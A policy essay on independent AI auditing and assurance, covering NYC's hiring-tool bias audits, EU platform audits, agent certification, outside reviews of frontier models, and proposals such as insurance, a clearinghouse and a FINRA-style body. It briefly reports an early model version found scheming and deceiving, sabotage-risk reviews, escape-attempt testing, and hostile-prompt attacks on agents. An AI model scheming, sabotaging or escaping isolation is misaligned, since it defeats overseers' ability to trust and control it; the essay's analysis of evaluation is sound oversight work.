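The big accounting networks are moving into AI assurance. PwC UK began selling independent assurance over clients' AI controls in July 2025, when it already advised companies on those controls (PwC UK, 2025). Scottish Financial News' *Demand for AI trust fuels new audit frontier* reported that Deloitte and EY were developing similar services, and compared this to the networks' earlier move into checking environmental and social claims. KPMG's service includes monitoring how AI agents behave (Bramwell, *KPMG Boosts AI Trust Services with New AI Assurance Offerings*). Smaller accounting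 firms have entered the market by becoming accredited certifiers, as Aprio did in July 2026 (O'Bannon, 2026, *Aprio Accredited to Certify Organizations On International AI Governance Standard*).

Specialist firms such as Holistic AI and BABL AI developed alongside the New York law. They tend to test particular products, while accountants have traditionally been strongest at checking controls and records.

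The best-known testers of frontier models are METR, an American nonprofit that measures how well models carry out long tasks on their own, and Apollo Research in London, which looks for models that pursue hidden aims while appearing to cooperate. METR does not take payment from developers for its evaluations, though it has accepted free access to models. Donations fund its work, including about $17 million in 2024 through the Audacious Project, a philanthropic fund. METR therefore has no evaluation fees to lose by reporting honestly, but developers still control its access to their models.

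### The accountants' certificate for AI agents

In October 2026 the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) announced a joint product with a start-up, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC). The two call it the first comprehensive, independent review of the business risk from AI systems and agents (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*). The product is still being piloted, and the Journal of Accountancy expects a full launch in early 2027.

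The product combines two existing checks. In a SOC 2 examination, an accountant assesses a company's controls over its information systems. AIUC-1 is a standard for AI agents, which are systems that take actions as well as answer questions. For a shop's customer-service agent, the SOC 2 examination might cover whether former employees can still log in to the customer database, while the AIUC-1 assessment might test whether a customer can trick the agent into revealing someone else's address. Sensiba, an accounting firm accredited to do these assessments, says the auditor reviews the agent's code, settings and logs, and that the agent is tested with thousands of hostile prompts.

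Desai adds that the joint product includes quarterly retesting. That is frequent for an audit, but a company that updates its agent every week would release about 13 versions between tests. The certificate also applies to a particular agent in business use and does not show whether the underlying frontier model was safe to release.

AIUC developed the standard with outside partners, accredits the auditors, and offers certification, auditing and insurance, according to Schellman. Under ISO/IEC 42001, separate organisations do more of these jobs. The auditors have overlapping interests too. Desai, who praised the joint product in *Fortune*, runs Schellman, the first firm authorised to audit against AIUC-1. KPMG sells AI assurance, had one of its own agents certified, and is joining the consortium that helps shape the standard. More than 900 tests of the agent found no critical or major vulnerabilities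 (CFO Dive). A buyer would need to know how hard the tests were before giving the number of tests much weight.

### New York's hiring law

New York City's Local Law 144 has produced the longest public record of compulsory AI audits. The city enacted it in December 2021 and began enforcing it on 5 July 2023. An employer may use an automated tool to screen applicants or choose people for promotion only if an independent auditor has tested the tool for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results and tell candidates that it uses the tool (NYC DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tool Roundtable with Audit Industry Stakeholders* (2023)).

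The auditor calculates how often the tool selects people of each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two. If the tool gives scores, the auditor calculates the share of each group that scores above the median. The auditor then divides each group's rate by the highest group's rate to get the group's *impact ratio*. In the imaginary hiring tool's first test, the impact ratio for women was 0.75.

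Local Law 144 requires an audit but sets no pass mark, so the employer could publish that figure and go on using the tool. American employers often aim for a ratio of at least 0.8 anyway, because federal agencies have long treated a lower one as a possible sign of discrimination. People who might sue the employer can therefore use an honest audit as evidence.

The law also lets employers judge whether it applies to them. It covers a tool only if the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions, including a human's. Two employers could use the same software and only one would need an audit, depending on how each describes its decisions.

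In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) tested whether job seekers could find employers' audit reports and notices to candidates. In October and November 2023, 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers, spending up to half an hour on each. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York, 14 had posted an audit.

The 95 percent of employers for which no audit was found did not necessarily break the law. An employer might not use a tool the law covers, might have decided that its tool fell outside the definition, or might send its notices by email, all of which can be lawful. It might also have never heard of the law, still be looking for an auditor, have posted the audit somewhere obscure, or have paid for an audit and kept it private. Outsiders cannot tell these cases apart, a situation Wright and colleagues call *null compliance*.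 The compliance rate depends on how many of the 391 employers used a covered tool, which nobody outside the companies knows. With 18 audits, the rate would be 90 percent if 20 employers used one and 9 percent if 200 did.

Of the 26 employers that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One said it had stopped using such tools for jobs in New York, which might count as a success for the law or as a way of avoiding it.

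There is better evidence that some employers hid bad results. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the published reports were below 0.8, yet auditors interviewed for a companion study said many tools on the market, perhaps most, had ratios below that level. Several auditors also said clients had paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to post the results. One employer took down a report that showed ratios below 0.8, though it may have stopped using the tool. The maximum fine is $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 a year for a single continuing violation. A discrimination lawsuit can cost far more, so a company's lawyers might prefer to risk the fine.

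### What the published audits left out

In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) spent hundreds of hours collecting every published audit they could find up to November 2024. The search yielded 116 audits in 44 reports. Three firms produced more than half of the reports, with Holistic AI and DCI Consulting Group at 20 percent each and BABL AI at 16 percent.

In this larger collection, 53 percent of the audits had at least one impact ratio below 0.8. This figure isn't directly comparable with Wright and colleagues' nine in 386, which counts individual ratios, because each audit contains many ratios and one low ratio is enough for an audit to count. All the low ratios came from comparing groups by race, or by race and sex together, rather than by sex alone.

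The missing data is a bigger problem than the low ratios. In 83 percent of the audits, the auditor did not know the race or sex of some applicants, and in several audits the applicants with missing data far outnumbered the rest. Suppose a tool selects 50 percent of white applicants and 40 of the 100 applicants known to be Black, for an impact ratio of 0.8, and another 60 applicants did not state their race. If all 60 were Black, the true ratio could be anywhere from 0.5, if the tool rejected them all, to 1.25, if it selected them all.

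Gerchick and colleagues did this calculation for every audit that gave enough information. In the worst case, 70 percent of the ratios could have been below 0.8, though the researchers consider it unlikely that all the missing applicants belonged to one group. If the missing applicants had the same mix of backgrounds as the known ones, 28 percent of the ratios could still have been below 0.8.

Some audits barely tested the product. The law allows test data when an employer has too few real applications, and 16 percent of the reports used it. In at least one case, the applicants' scores came from a random-number generator, so the audit could not show how the tool treats real people. The law also lets employers pool their data, so an employer can post an audit that includes few or none of its own applicants. One auditor said that tools had "passed" even where it lacked demographic data for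 most applicants. The researchers found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool.

Gerchick and colleagues could find a 2024 successor for only 13 of 25 audit reports from 2023. Almost all the employers in those cases had kept the same auditor, which may mean they were satisfied or just that switching was difficult.

### An agency that did not look

New York's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection relies mainly on complaints to enforce the law. The State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, examined the department's work from July 2023 to June 2025 and called its enforcement "ineffective". When the Comptroller's staff phoned the city's information line to complain about hiring tools, 75 percent of their calls never reached the department, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). One caller was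 told to take the complaint to the employer.

The department had also reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller looked at the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, involving auditors' independence, the data and methods, and how employers posted the results. The department had not used its own enforcement workbook or asked the city's technology office for help. The department's staff could have caught many of these problems without knowing much about AI.

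All 32 companies came from lists of employers that had already published audits (Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*), so the review could identify employers that had posted poor audits but not those that had posted none. An employer that feared enforcement would have been safer not publishing one.

The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and had limited resources. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It refused to research why so few people complained, to set up a process for finding violations without a complaint, or to investigate all of the Comptroller's 17 findings. Timko and Schmidt, who work for DCI, one of the main auditors under this law, still expect stricter enforcement. But unless the city searches for employers that have posted nothing, it will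 not learn how many should have. In *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, published in September 2026, the Center for Democracy and Technology judges that the law was probably too narrow to change employers' behaviour much.

### Europe's audits of online platforms

The European Union avoided the problem of scope by naming the companies that must be audited. Under its Digital Services Act, the European Commission designates online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, and each must pay for an independent audit every year. These audits are only partly about AI, because they cover the company's duties under the Act, such as handling complaints about illegal content and assessing the risks from the algorithms that recommend posts.

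The platform chooses its own auditor, and no authority licenses auditors. But the Act bars fees that depend on the result, and it bars auditors that have sold the platform other services related to the audited matters in the previous 12 months. A firm may not audit the same platform for more than ten years in a row.

The platforms published their first reports in late 2024. EY audited Google and Meta, KPMG audited TikTok, FTI Consulting audited X, and Holistic AI audited Wikipedia. An auditor rates compliance with each duty as positive, positive with comments, or negative, and a single negative rating makes the overall opinion negative. Several of the largest platforms therefore received negative opinions, even though their auditors thought they had met most of their duties.

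Auditors were thus willing to fail very large clients. In the honesty condition, the rules probably lowered *q*, the chance of losing the client over an honest report. A negative opinion is less embarrassing when almost every platform fails on something, and it carries no automatic penalty. The platform has a month to say how it will carry out the auditor's recommendations or explain why it will not. The Commission has to build its own case before it can fine a platform, by up to 6 percent of its worldwide turnover.

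Critics objected that auditors often accepted the platforms' own reading of vague duties. Suppose the Act requires a prompt reply to a complaint, and a platform defines "prompt" as within ten days. An auditor who checks only that replies arrive within ten days has let the client set the standard. An Illinois auditor might do the same with a weak frontier AI framework. Some auditors also declined to reach conclusions on duties that the Commission was already investigating. That caution is understandable, but it left the reports with the fewest findings on some of the most important questions.

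### Outside reviews of frontier models

Outsiders have examined frontier developers more closely since 2025, usually by invitation. When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 in August 2025, OpenAI let it read the model's reasoning and gave it written assurances about how the model was trained. METR concluded that the model was unlikely to cause a catastrophe through the routes it had examined, provided those assurances were true. METR disclosed that OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve its report before publication, a condition few readers would accept from a financial auditor.

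Later that year Anthropic published a pilot report on the risk that its models might sabotage people's work, and asked METR to review it. Anthropic had concluded that the risk was very low but not negligible. METR, which saw material that Anthropic withheld from the public version, agreed about the level of risk but disagreed with parts of the argument. Anthropic published the criticism alongside its own report, so readers could see weaknesses in the reasoning that a certificate would not have shown.

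Some reviews came early enough to affect the product. In 2025, Apollo Research tested an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and found so much scheming and deception that it advised against releasing that version, even inside the company. Anthropic published the advice and said later training had largely fixed the problem. Before OpenAI released the weights of its gpt-oss models, METR and other outside experts reviewed its method for estimating how dangerous the models could become if someone retrained them. OpenAI adopted some of the reviewers' recommendations and explained why it rejected others.

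By 2026 the disagreements were about how to interpret the tests. AISI and Anthropic, for example, disagreed about why newer models behaved better. These exchanges are encouraging, but the developers chose the reviewers and the terms. If another developer refused a review, or ended one after seeing an unwelcome draft, the public might never find out. Published reviews could therefore have the same selection bias as New York's published audits.

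### A method for ordinary AI systems

METR will never examine most AI systems, and auditors of ordinary software still have no agreed method. In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) present a prototype method from Carnegie Mellon University. They avoid the word "audit" because they associate it with checking outcomes after the fact and punishing failure. They want an outside assessor to examine both the process and the results at several points in a system's life, and to recommend improvements.

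The assessor starts with a chart of who is responsible for what at each stage, from deciding whether to build the system to monitoring it in use. The assessor then interviews these people with a prepared list of questions, and compares their answers and the system's data, models and test results with a rubric of good practice. Finally, the assessor writes a report with recommendations, using a template that draws on accounting. For the hiring tool, the chart might show that nobody was responsible for checking its recommendations after the sale, which New York's bias audit would not cover.

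The researchers tried the method on two real systems, one that tags business documents at a large private company and one that helps a public agency allocate housing assistance. They also interviewed six experts in AI assurance, auditing or governance. They report early evidence that the method can be used in different organisations and to find problems specific to each system.

The evidence is limited to two systems and six interviews, and the people who designed the method also applied it. Kim and colleagues call for larger and longer studies, and do not claim to show that a better process causes better results. Having two teams assess the same system separately would also help. If their reports differed greatly, a licensing body could not fairly use the method to judge an auditor.

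### What a licence might have changed

No government has yet run a licensed market of competing AI auditors, so the evidence so far can't show whether fear of losing a licence would keep them honest. New York's experience does suggest which failures licensing could fix. A licensing body could have revoked the licence of an auditor that tested a tool with random numbers, or refused to recognise one with financial ties to its client. But it would have had to read the audits to find these failures, and a public body can miss problems, as New York's city department did when it found one where the Comptroller found 17.

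Other failures had little to do with the auditors. Employers decided for themselves whether the law covered them, some kept bad results private, and the law allowed them to keep using a tool regardless of what the audit found. Licensing auditors would not have changed any of this. California's voluntary scheme has similar gaps, and Illinois has closed more of them without licensing auditors.

The reviews of frontier models are also a poor guide to how a licensed market would work, because METR has no fees at stake. Nobody has yet seen how a commercial auditor with only a few frontier clients behaves when it finds that a client's most valuable model is unsafe.

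## What other arrangements could do the job?

Some people who want outside checks on frontier AI would rather not depend on a commercial auditor's willingness to fail its biggest client. They have proposed four alternatives. Insurers could judge the risk with their own money at stake, a neutral clearinghouse could assign the auditors, a government agency could test and approve models, or the industry could fund a single watchdog under public supervision.

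| Arrangement | Who chooses the assessor? | Who pays? | Who bears the loss from a wrong verdict? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory insurance | The developer chooses an insurer, which chooses any evaluators | The developer, through its premium | The insurer up to the policy limit, then the developer until its money runs out, then the victims |
| Clearinghouse | The clearinghouse | Developers, through fees to a common fund | The victims, and the developer if they sue; the auditor may lose its accreditation |
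| Government approval | The agency, which tests models itself or authorises others to do it | Taxpayers, or developers through fees | The victims, and the developer if they sue; the agency rarely pays |
| Single industry body | The body, which mostly uses its own staff | The industry, through compulsory fees | The victims, and the developer if they sue; the supervising agency may penalise the body |

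### Compulsory insurance

Gabriel Weil, a law professor and a fellow at the Institute for Law & AI, made the case for insurance in a July 2026 essay for AI Frontiers. Under his proposal, the law would require frontier developers to carry a minimum amount of liability insurance. An insurer would lose money on claims if it charged a dangerous developer too little and lose the client if it charged too much, so it would have a reason to find out how dangerous the developer was. It could hire the same specialists as an IVO and make coverage conditional on the developer fixing the problems they found.

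In the honesty condition, an auditor loses from a false pass only if someone exposes it, whereas an insurer has to pay whenever a covered claim succeeds, even if nobody learns that its assessment was careless.

Weil points out that UL, the electrical testing laboratory, began in 1894 with backing from fire insurers, who lost money when buildings burned. Today manufacturers pay UL, and he thinks this arrangement still works because a product's buyers are usually the people it might hurt, so they want strict tests. But a rogue AI model could attack a company that had never dealt with its developer, and the developer's customers have less reason to demand protection for strangers.

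Weil and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, warned that insurance probably will not work without strong liability law. An insurer has little to lose if nobody can sue its client, so a broad liability shield would defeat the purpose of the insurance.

Catastrophes are the hardest test for insurance. Suppose a model has a 0.5 percent chance each year of causing $100 billion of harm, and the developer's policy pays out at most $2 billion. The expected harm is $500 million a year, but the insurer expects to pay only $10 million of it. A $50 million safeguard that halved the risk would prevent $250 million of expected harm a year but save the insurer only $5 million, so the insurer would have no financial reason to insist on it.

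Weil accepts that an insurer has no more at stake than a paid auditor once losses exceed the policy limit. He would require insurers to disclose their risk assessments, hold them accountable for false ones, and keep public oversight of extreme risks. He argues that the precautions that prevent ordinary losses, such as protecting models from theft, largely prevent catastrophes too. This argument is weaker for a filter on questions about biological weapons, because the filter might prevent very few ordinary insurance claims.

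Several schemes would put more money behind the promise to pay:

- Every developer could owe a share of the damages when one of them caused a catastrophe, as American nuclear operators do after a reactor accident. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) suggested that developers would then watch one another and might set up a mutual insurer, as many large law firms have.
- Developers could issue catastrophe bonds, an idea in AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable*. Investors would put up the money in advance, earn regular payments and risk losing their money if a defined disaster occurred.
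- Trout (2024) proposed compulsory government cover, with a price that depends on each developer's risk. The government would then need to estimate the risk itself, and Trout concedes that no government could pay for an existential disaster.

The shortage of data on past claims is a smaller obstacle. Insurers covered satellite launches and nuclear reactors before there was a history of losses to draw on. Weil says an insurer only needs a price at which it is willing to offer coverage, and can charge more when a model is hard to evaluate. Developers could then lower their premiums by being more open.

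So far, though, some insurers have responded to uncertainty by withdrawing. According to Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions*, AIG, Great American and WR Berkley have asked regulators for permission to limit their liability for mistakes by AI agents and chatbots. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* explains that insurers cannot see which models their clients use or whether the promised controls exist. It adds that cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature and never developed a way to verify clients' security. That is evidence against assuming that insurers will build good tests just because they pay the claims. A frontier developer's insurer would have only one company to examine, though, and could refuse to cover it unless the company gave it access.

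Competition among insurers could bring back the race to the bottom by driving premiums too low. If a developer has a 1 percent chance of a huge claim each year, an insurer that charges far too little still has a 90 percent chance of going ten years without one. Its managers would look successful, and many developers would switch to it.

Weil answers that the government would check that insurers had enough capital, which he says requires no expertise in AI. But officials cannot judge how much capital is enough without some idea of how likely claims are, so insurance would reduce the government's need for expertise but not remove it.

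Having fewer insurers might also lead to more safety research. The Institute for Law & AI notes that fireproofing one house also protects its neighbours, so an insurer that covers the whole neighbourhood gains more from the work than the owner does. An insurer that covered most AI developers might likewise pay for research that they could all use. But it would have little competition, so it could more easily overcharge them or do its assessments badly.

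### A clearinghouse that assigns the auditors

Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh would keep private auditors but stop developers from choosing them. In *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026), they propose that Congress create a federal clearinghouse to oversee AI audit firms. The clearinghouse would accredit auditors that met minimum standards, use fees from participating developers to help new firms enter the market, and assign an auditor to each audit.

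Assigning auditors and paying them centrally were also part of the package that made auditors more honest in the Gujarat trial. Pooled money would help small auditors survive. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* describes their funding as brittle, because many depend on the AI companies whose products they assess.

The weak point is that participation would be voluntary, so a careless developer could stay out and an unhappy one could leave. If six developers paid equal fees, the fund would lose 17 percent of its income when one left. A developer could therefore threaten to leave the clearinghouse, as it can now threaten to leave its auditor, and the clearinghouse might respond by assigning gentler auditors.

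Congress could solve this by requiring both the audits and the fees, as it did with the fee that funds the PCAOB. The federal bills already require audits, so a clearinghouse could fit into them.

Garcia and Siegel Singh favour private auditors partly because they expect recent Supreme Court decisions to erode federal agencies' expertise and independence from party politics. But the clearinghouse they propose would also be a federal body, so a president who disliked audits might be able to weaken it.

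If auditors were assigned, they could also no longer win clients by inventing better tests, and that incentive to innovate is a large part of Hadfield and Clark's case for a market. The clearinghouse could restore some of it by giving more work to the auditors that found the most planted flaws.

### Government testing and approval

In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for an AI regulator like the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). He had previously supported only transparency laws because he thought detailed rules written too early would miss the real dangers. He changed his mind after Anthropic's Mythos Preview showed how much damage a frontier model's hacking skills could do.

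Amodei wants compulsory outside tests for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse. The government could block or reverse the release of a model that posed an unacceptable risk. This power would cover only those four risks, and the law would have to guard against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions.

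The comparison with aviation suggests that public employees would do the testing, but Amodei would also accept private organisations that the government authorised and inspected. He calls that option "regulatory markets", Hadfield and Clark's term. The FAA itself delegates heavily, including most of the certification work on the Boeing 737 MAX. Amodei's plan is distinctive because it would give the government the power to stop a release.

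Anthropic (2026) published a more detailed framework alongside the essay. According to Quartz (2026), it would cover models trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, a tenth of the Illinois threshold, if the developer earned more than $500 million from AI or spent more than $1 billion on AI research and development. Developers would test their own models and publish summaries of the results, and at least one independent evaluator would review the findings.

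The California Assembly committee's analysis of SB 813 quotes the rules for evaluators. An evaluator could not have a financial interest in the developer. It would get the unredacted risk report, access to the most capable models and reasonable answers to its questions. It would publish a review assessing the developer's reasoning and redactions, and could criticise the developer's conduct during the review. It would have to protect confidential information but could otherwise publish freely. A developer therefore could not require its lawyers to approve the review before publication, as OpenAI required for METR's report on GPT-5.

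But the developer would still hire the evaluator. The framework suggests that governments explore licensing and provide public or pooled funding, which would reduce the evaluator's dependence on any one developer.

Anthropic has an interest in the outcome. It would have to pay for the tests, and its own products could be blocked. But testing costs are a smaller burden for a very large company than for a smaller competitor above the same threshold, and official approval could reassure customers and investors. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when it made the proposal (Rozen, 2026, *Anthropic urges US not to block state AI laws*). These interests are a good reason for someone else to set the thresholds and pass marks, though they don't make the proposal wrong.

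Governments can already do some of this testing. Britain's AISI has tested frontier models for hacking, sabotage and attempts to escape from isolated environments. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation evaluates frontier models before release. An executive order of 2 June 2026 set up voluntary federal vetting of the most advanced models for up to a month before release, according to Newsday (2026). An earlier draft had allowed 90 days. *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (PPC Land, 2026) reported that the administration cut the period after industry objected.

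Officials can also use their power unpredictably. Shortly after Amodei's essay appeared, the Commerce Department made Anthropic suspend foreign users' access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to Fudan University's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026). The restriction ended after informal negotiations. Secrecy is another problem, because outsiders cannot judge whether an agency is treating companies equally if they do not know its criteria. In Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), advocates asked the president to publish the rules for the voluntary vetting.

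Opponents worry most about delay. The investor David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said that Amodei wanted "a DMV for AI", referring to the state offices where Americans queue for driving licences. Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026) counters that many industries thrive under safety regulation. Amodei's own essay supports both sides, since he cites aviation as a model but complains that drugs take seven or eight years to get through the regulatory process.

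An agency also has reasons to be too cautious. The public will blame it for approving a dangerous model, but few people will notice the benefits they missed while it delayed a safe one. The agency rarely has to compensate the people harmed by either mistake. In 1984 the Supreme Court ruled that victims could not sue the government over the FAA's decision to certify an airliner after only spot checks. Deadlines, published criteria and a right of appeal would limit delay and favouritism, but a deadline is dangerous if models are approved automatically when testers run out of time.

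### A single industry body

Hadfield's precedent, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), writes rules for American stockbrokers, inspects the brokers and enforces the rules. Brokerage firms that deal with the public generally have to join. More than 3,000 firms fund it through fees based mainly on their revenue, trading and number of registered brokers. Brokers can appeal FINRA's decisions to the SEC, which supervises it, and then to a court.

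By the summer of 2026 this approach had powerful supporters. *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, wanted a similar body to vet frontier models before release and, if necessary, slow the industry down. Washington Legal Foundation (2026) listed Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Senator Dave McCormick among the approach's backers. In July, *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (Claims Journal, 2026) reported that the Trump administration was considering such a body.

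FINRA's record is mixed. It disciplines brokers regularly, but it missed the financier Allen Stanford's $7 billion fraud. Its own 2009 review found that it had received several credible warnings, starting in 2003. Bernard Madoff's brokerage was also a member, though he ran his fraud through an advisory business that FINRA had no power to inspect. Steele (2026), in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader...*, concludes from the history of financial regulation that self-regulatory bodies can play a narrow role but cannot replace public oversight.

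The danger is that the industry will control its own regulator. FINRA's chairman is the chief operating officer of Raymond James Financial, a large brokerage group, according to FINRA (2026). A similar body for AI would be easier for its members to control. If it drew equal fees from six developers, each would supply a sixth of its income, while the average FINRA member supplies less than one three-thousandth of FINRA's.

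*Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) proposes three safeguards against this danger. The AI body's board would have an independent majority, like FINRA's, which has 12 public governors and 10 from the industry. Companies that provide computing power would fund the body, so that no developer could threaten to withhold its funding. If the body failed to write an adequate rule, the supervising agency could impose its own.

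These are good answers to the problems of money and idleness, but Thomas would also require new independent governors to win the support of most of the industry governors. He wants the industry to respect the governors, but this rule would let developers keep out a critic they feared.

Thomas also argues that a private body could pay AI engineers about $1 million a year, which Congress would not allow for civil servants. A private body might also be better protected from politics, because the president can now remove the heads of independent agencies at will. But being private is not enough protection by itself. The SEC replaced nearly all the members of the PCAOB, which is also private. Thomas would therefore let only the AI body's own board remove its members.

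Stock exchanges are another kind of self-regulating body, and one has already proposed rules for AI. Traders Magazine's *Long-Term Stock Exchange Files Proposed AI Safety Standards With The SEC* (2026) describes standards that would require a yearly independent examination of a company's AI risk policies and safeguards, with public reporting. But a company that disliked the standards could list its shares on a different exchange, so the proposal lacks FINRA's main strength, compulsory membership.

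### Combining them with competing auditors

Insurance would be the easiest arrangement to combine with a market of private auditors. Auditors would still compete, but for work from insurers, who lose money if an audit misses a costly fault. Weil says an amendment to the FRONTIER Act could connect insurance to the auditing market. A clearinghouse would also keep several auditors in business, but it would end their competition for clients.

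The other two proposals could either replace private auditors or use them. A government agency could do all the testing itself, or it could make the final decision after reading private auditors' reports. Thomas's industry body would audit developers with its own staff, leaving little for competing auditors to do. The Cato Institute describes a looser version, in which accredited evaluators would test models and audit developers while independent technical organisations kept the standards up to date.

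Combining some of these arrangements would require compromises. For example, an insurer wants to choose its own evaluator, but a clearinghouse is meant to prevent anyone with a stake in the result from making that choice. The clearinghouse could assign the official auditor and let the insurer pay for a second opinion. The developer should be able to challenge the second opinion, since the insurer might want a harsh report to justify a higher premium.

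Whoever hires the assessor, the assessor still needs a test that works. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a critique of OpenAI's federal plan, found that the plan was much more specific about overriding state laws than about how to measure risk or who would do it. Insurers, public testers and an industry body would all need methods for measuring risk too. Until those methods exist, an insurer can charge more to cover its uncertainty, but an agency deciding whether a model can be released must either approve or refuse.
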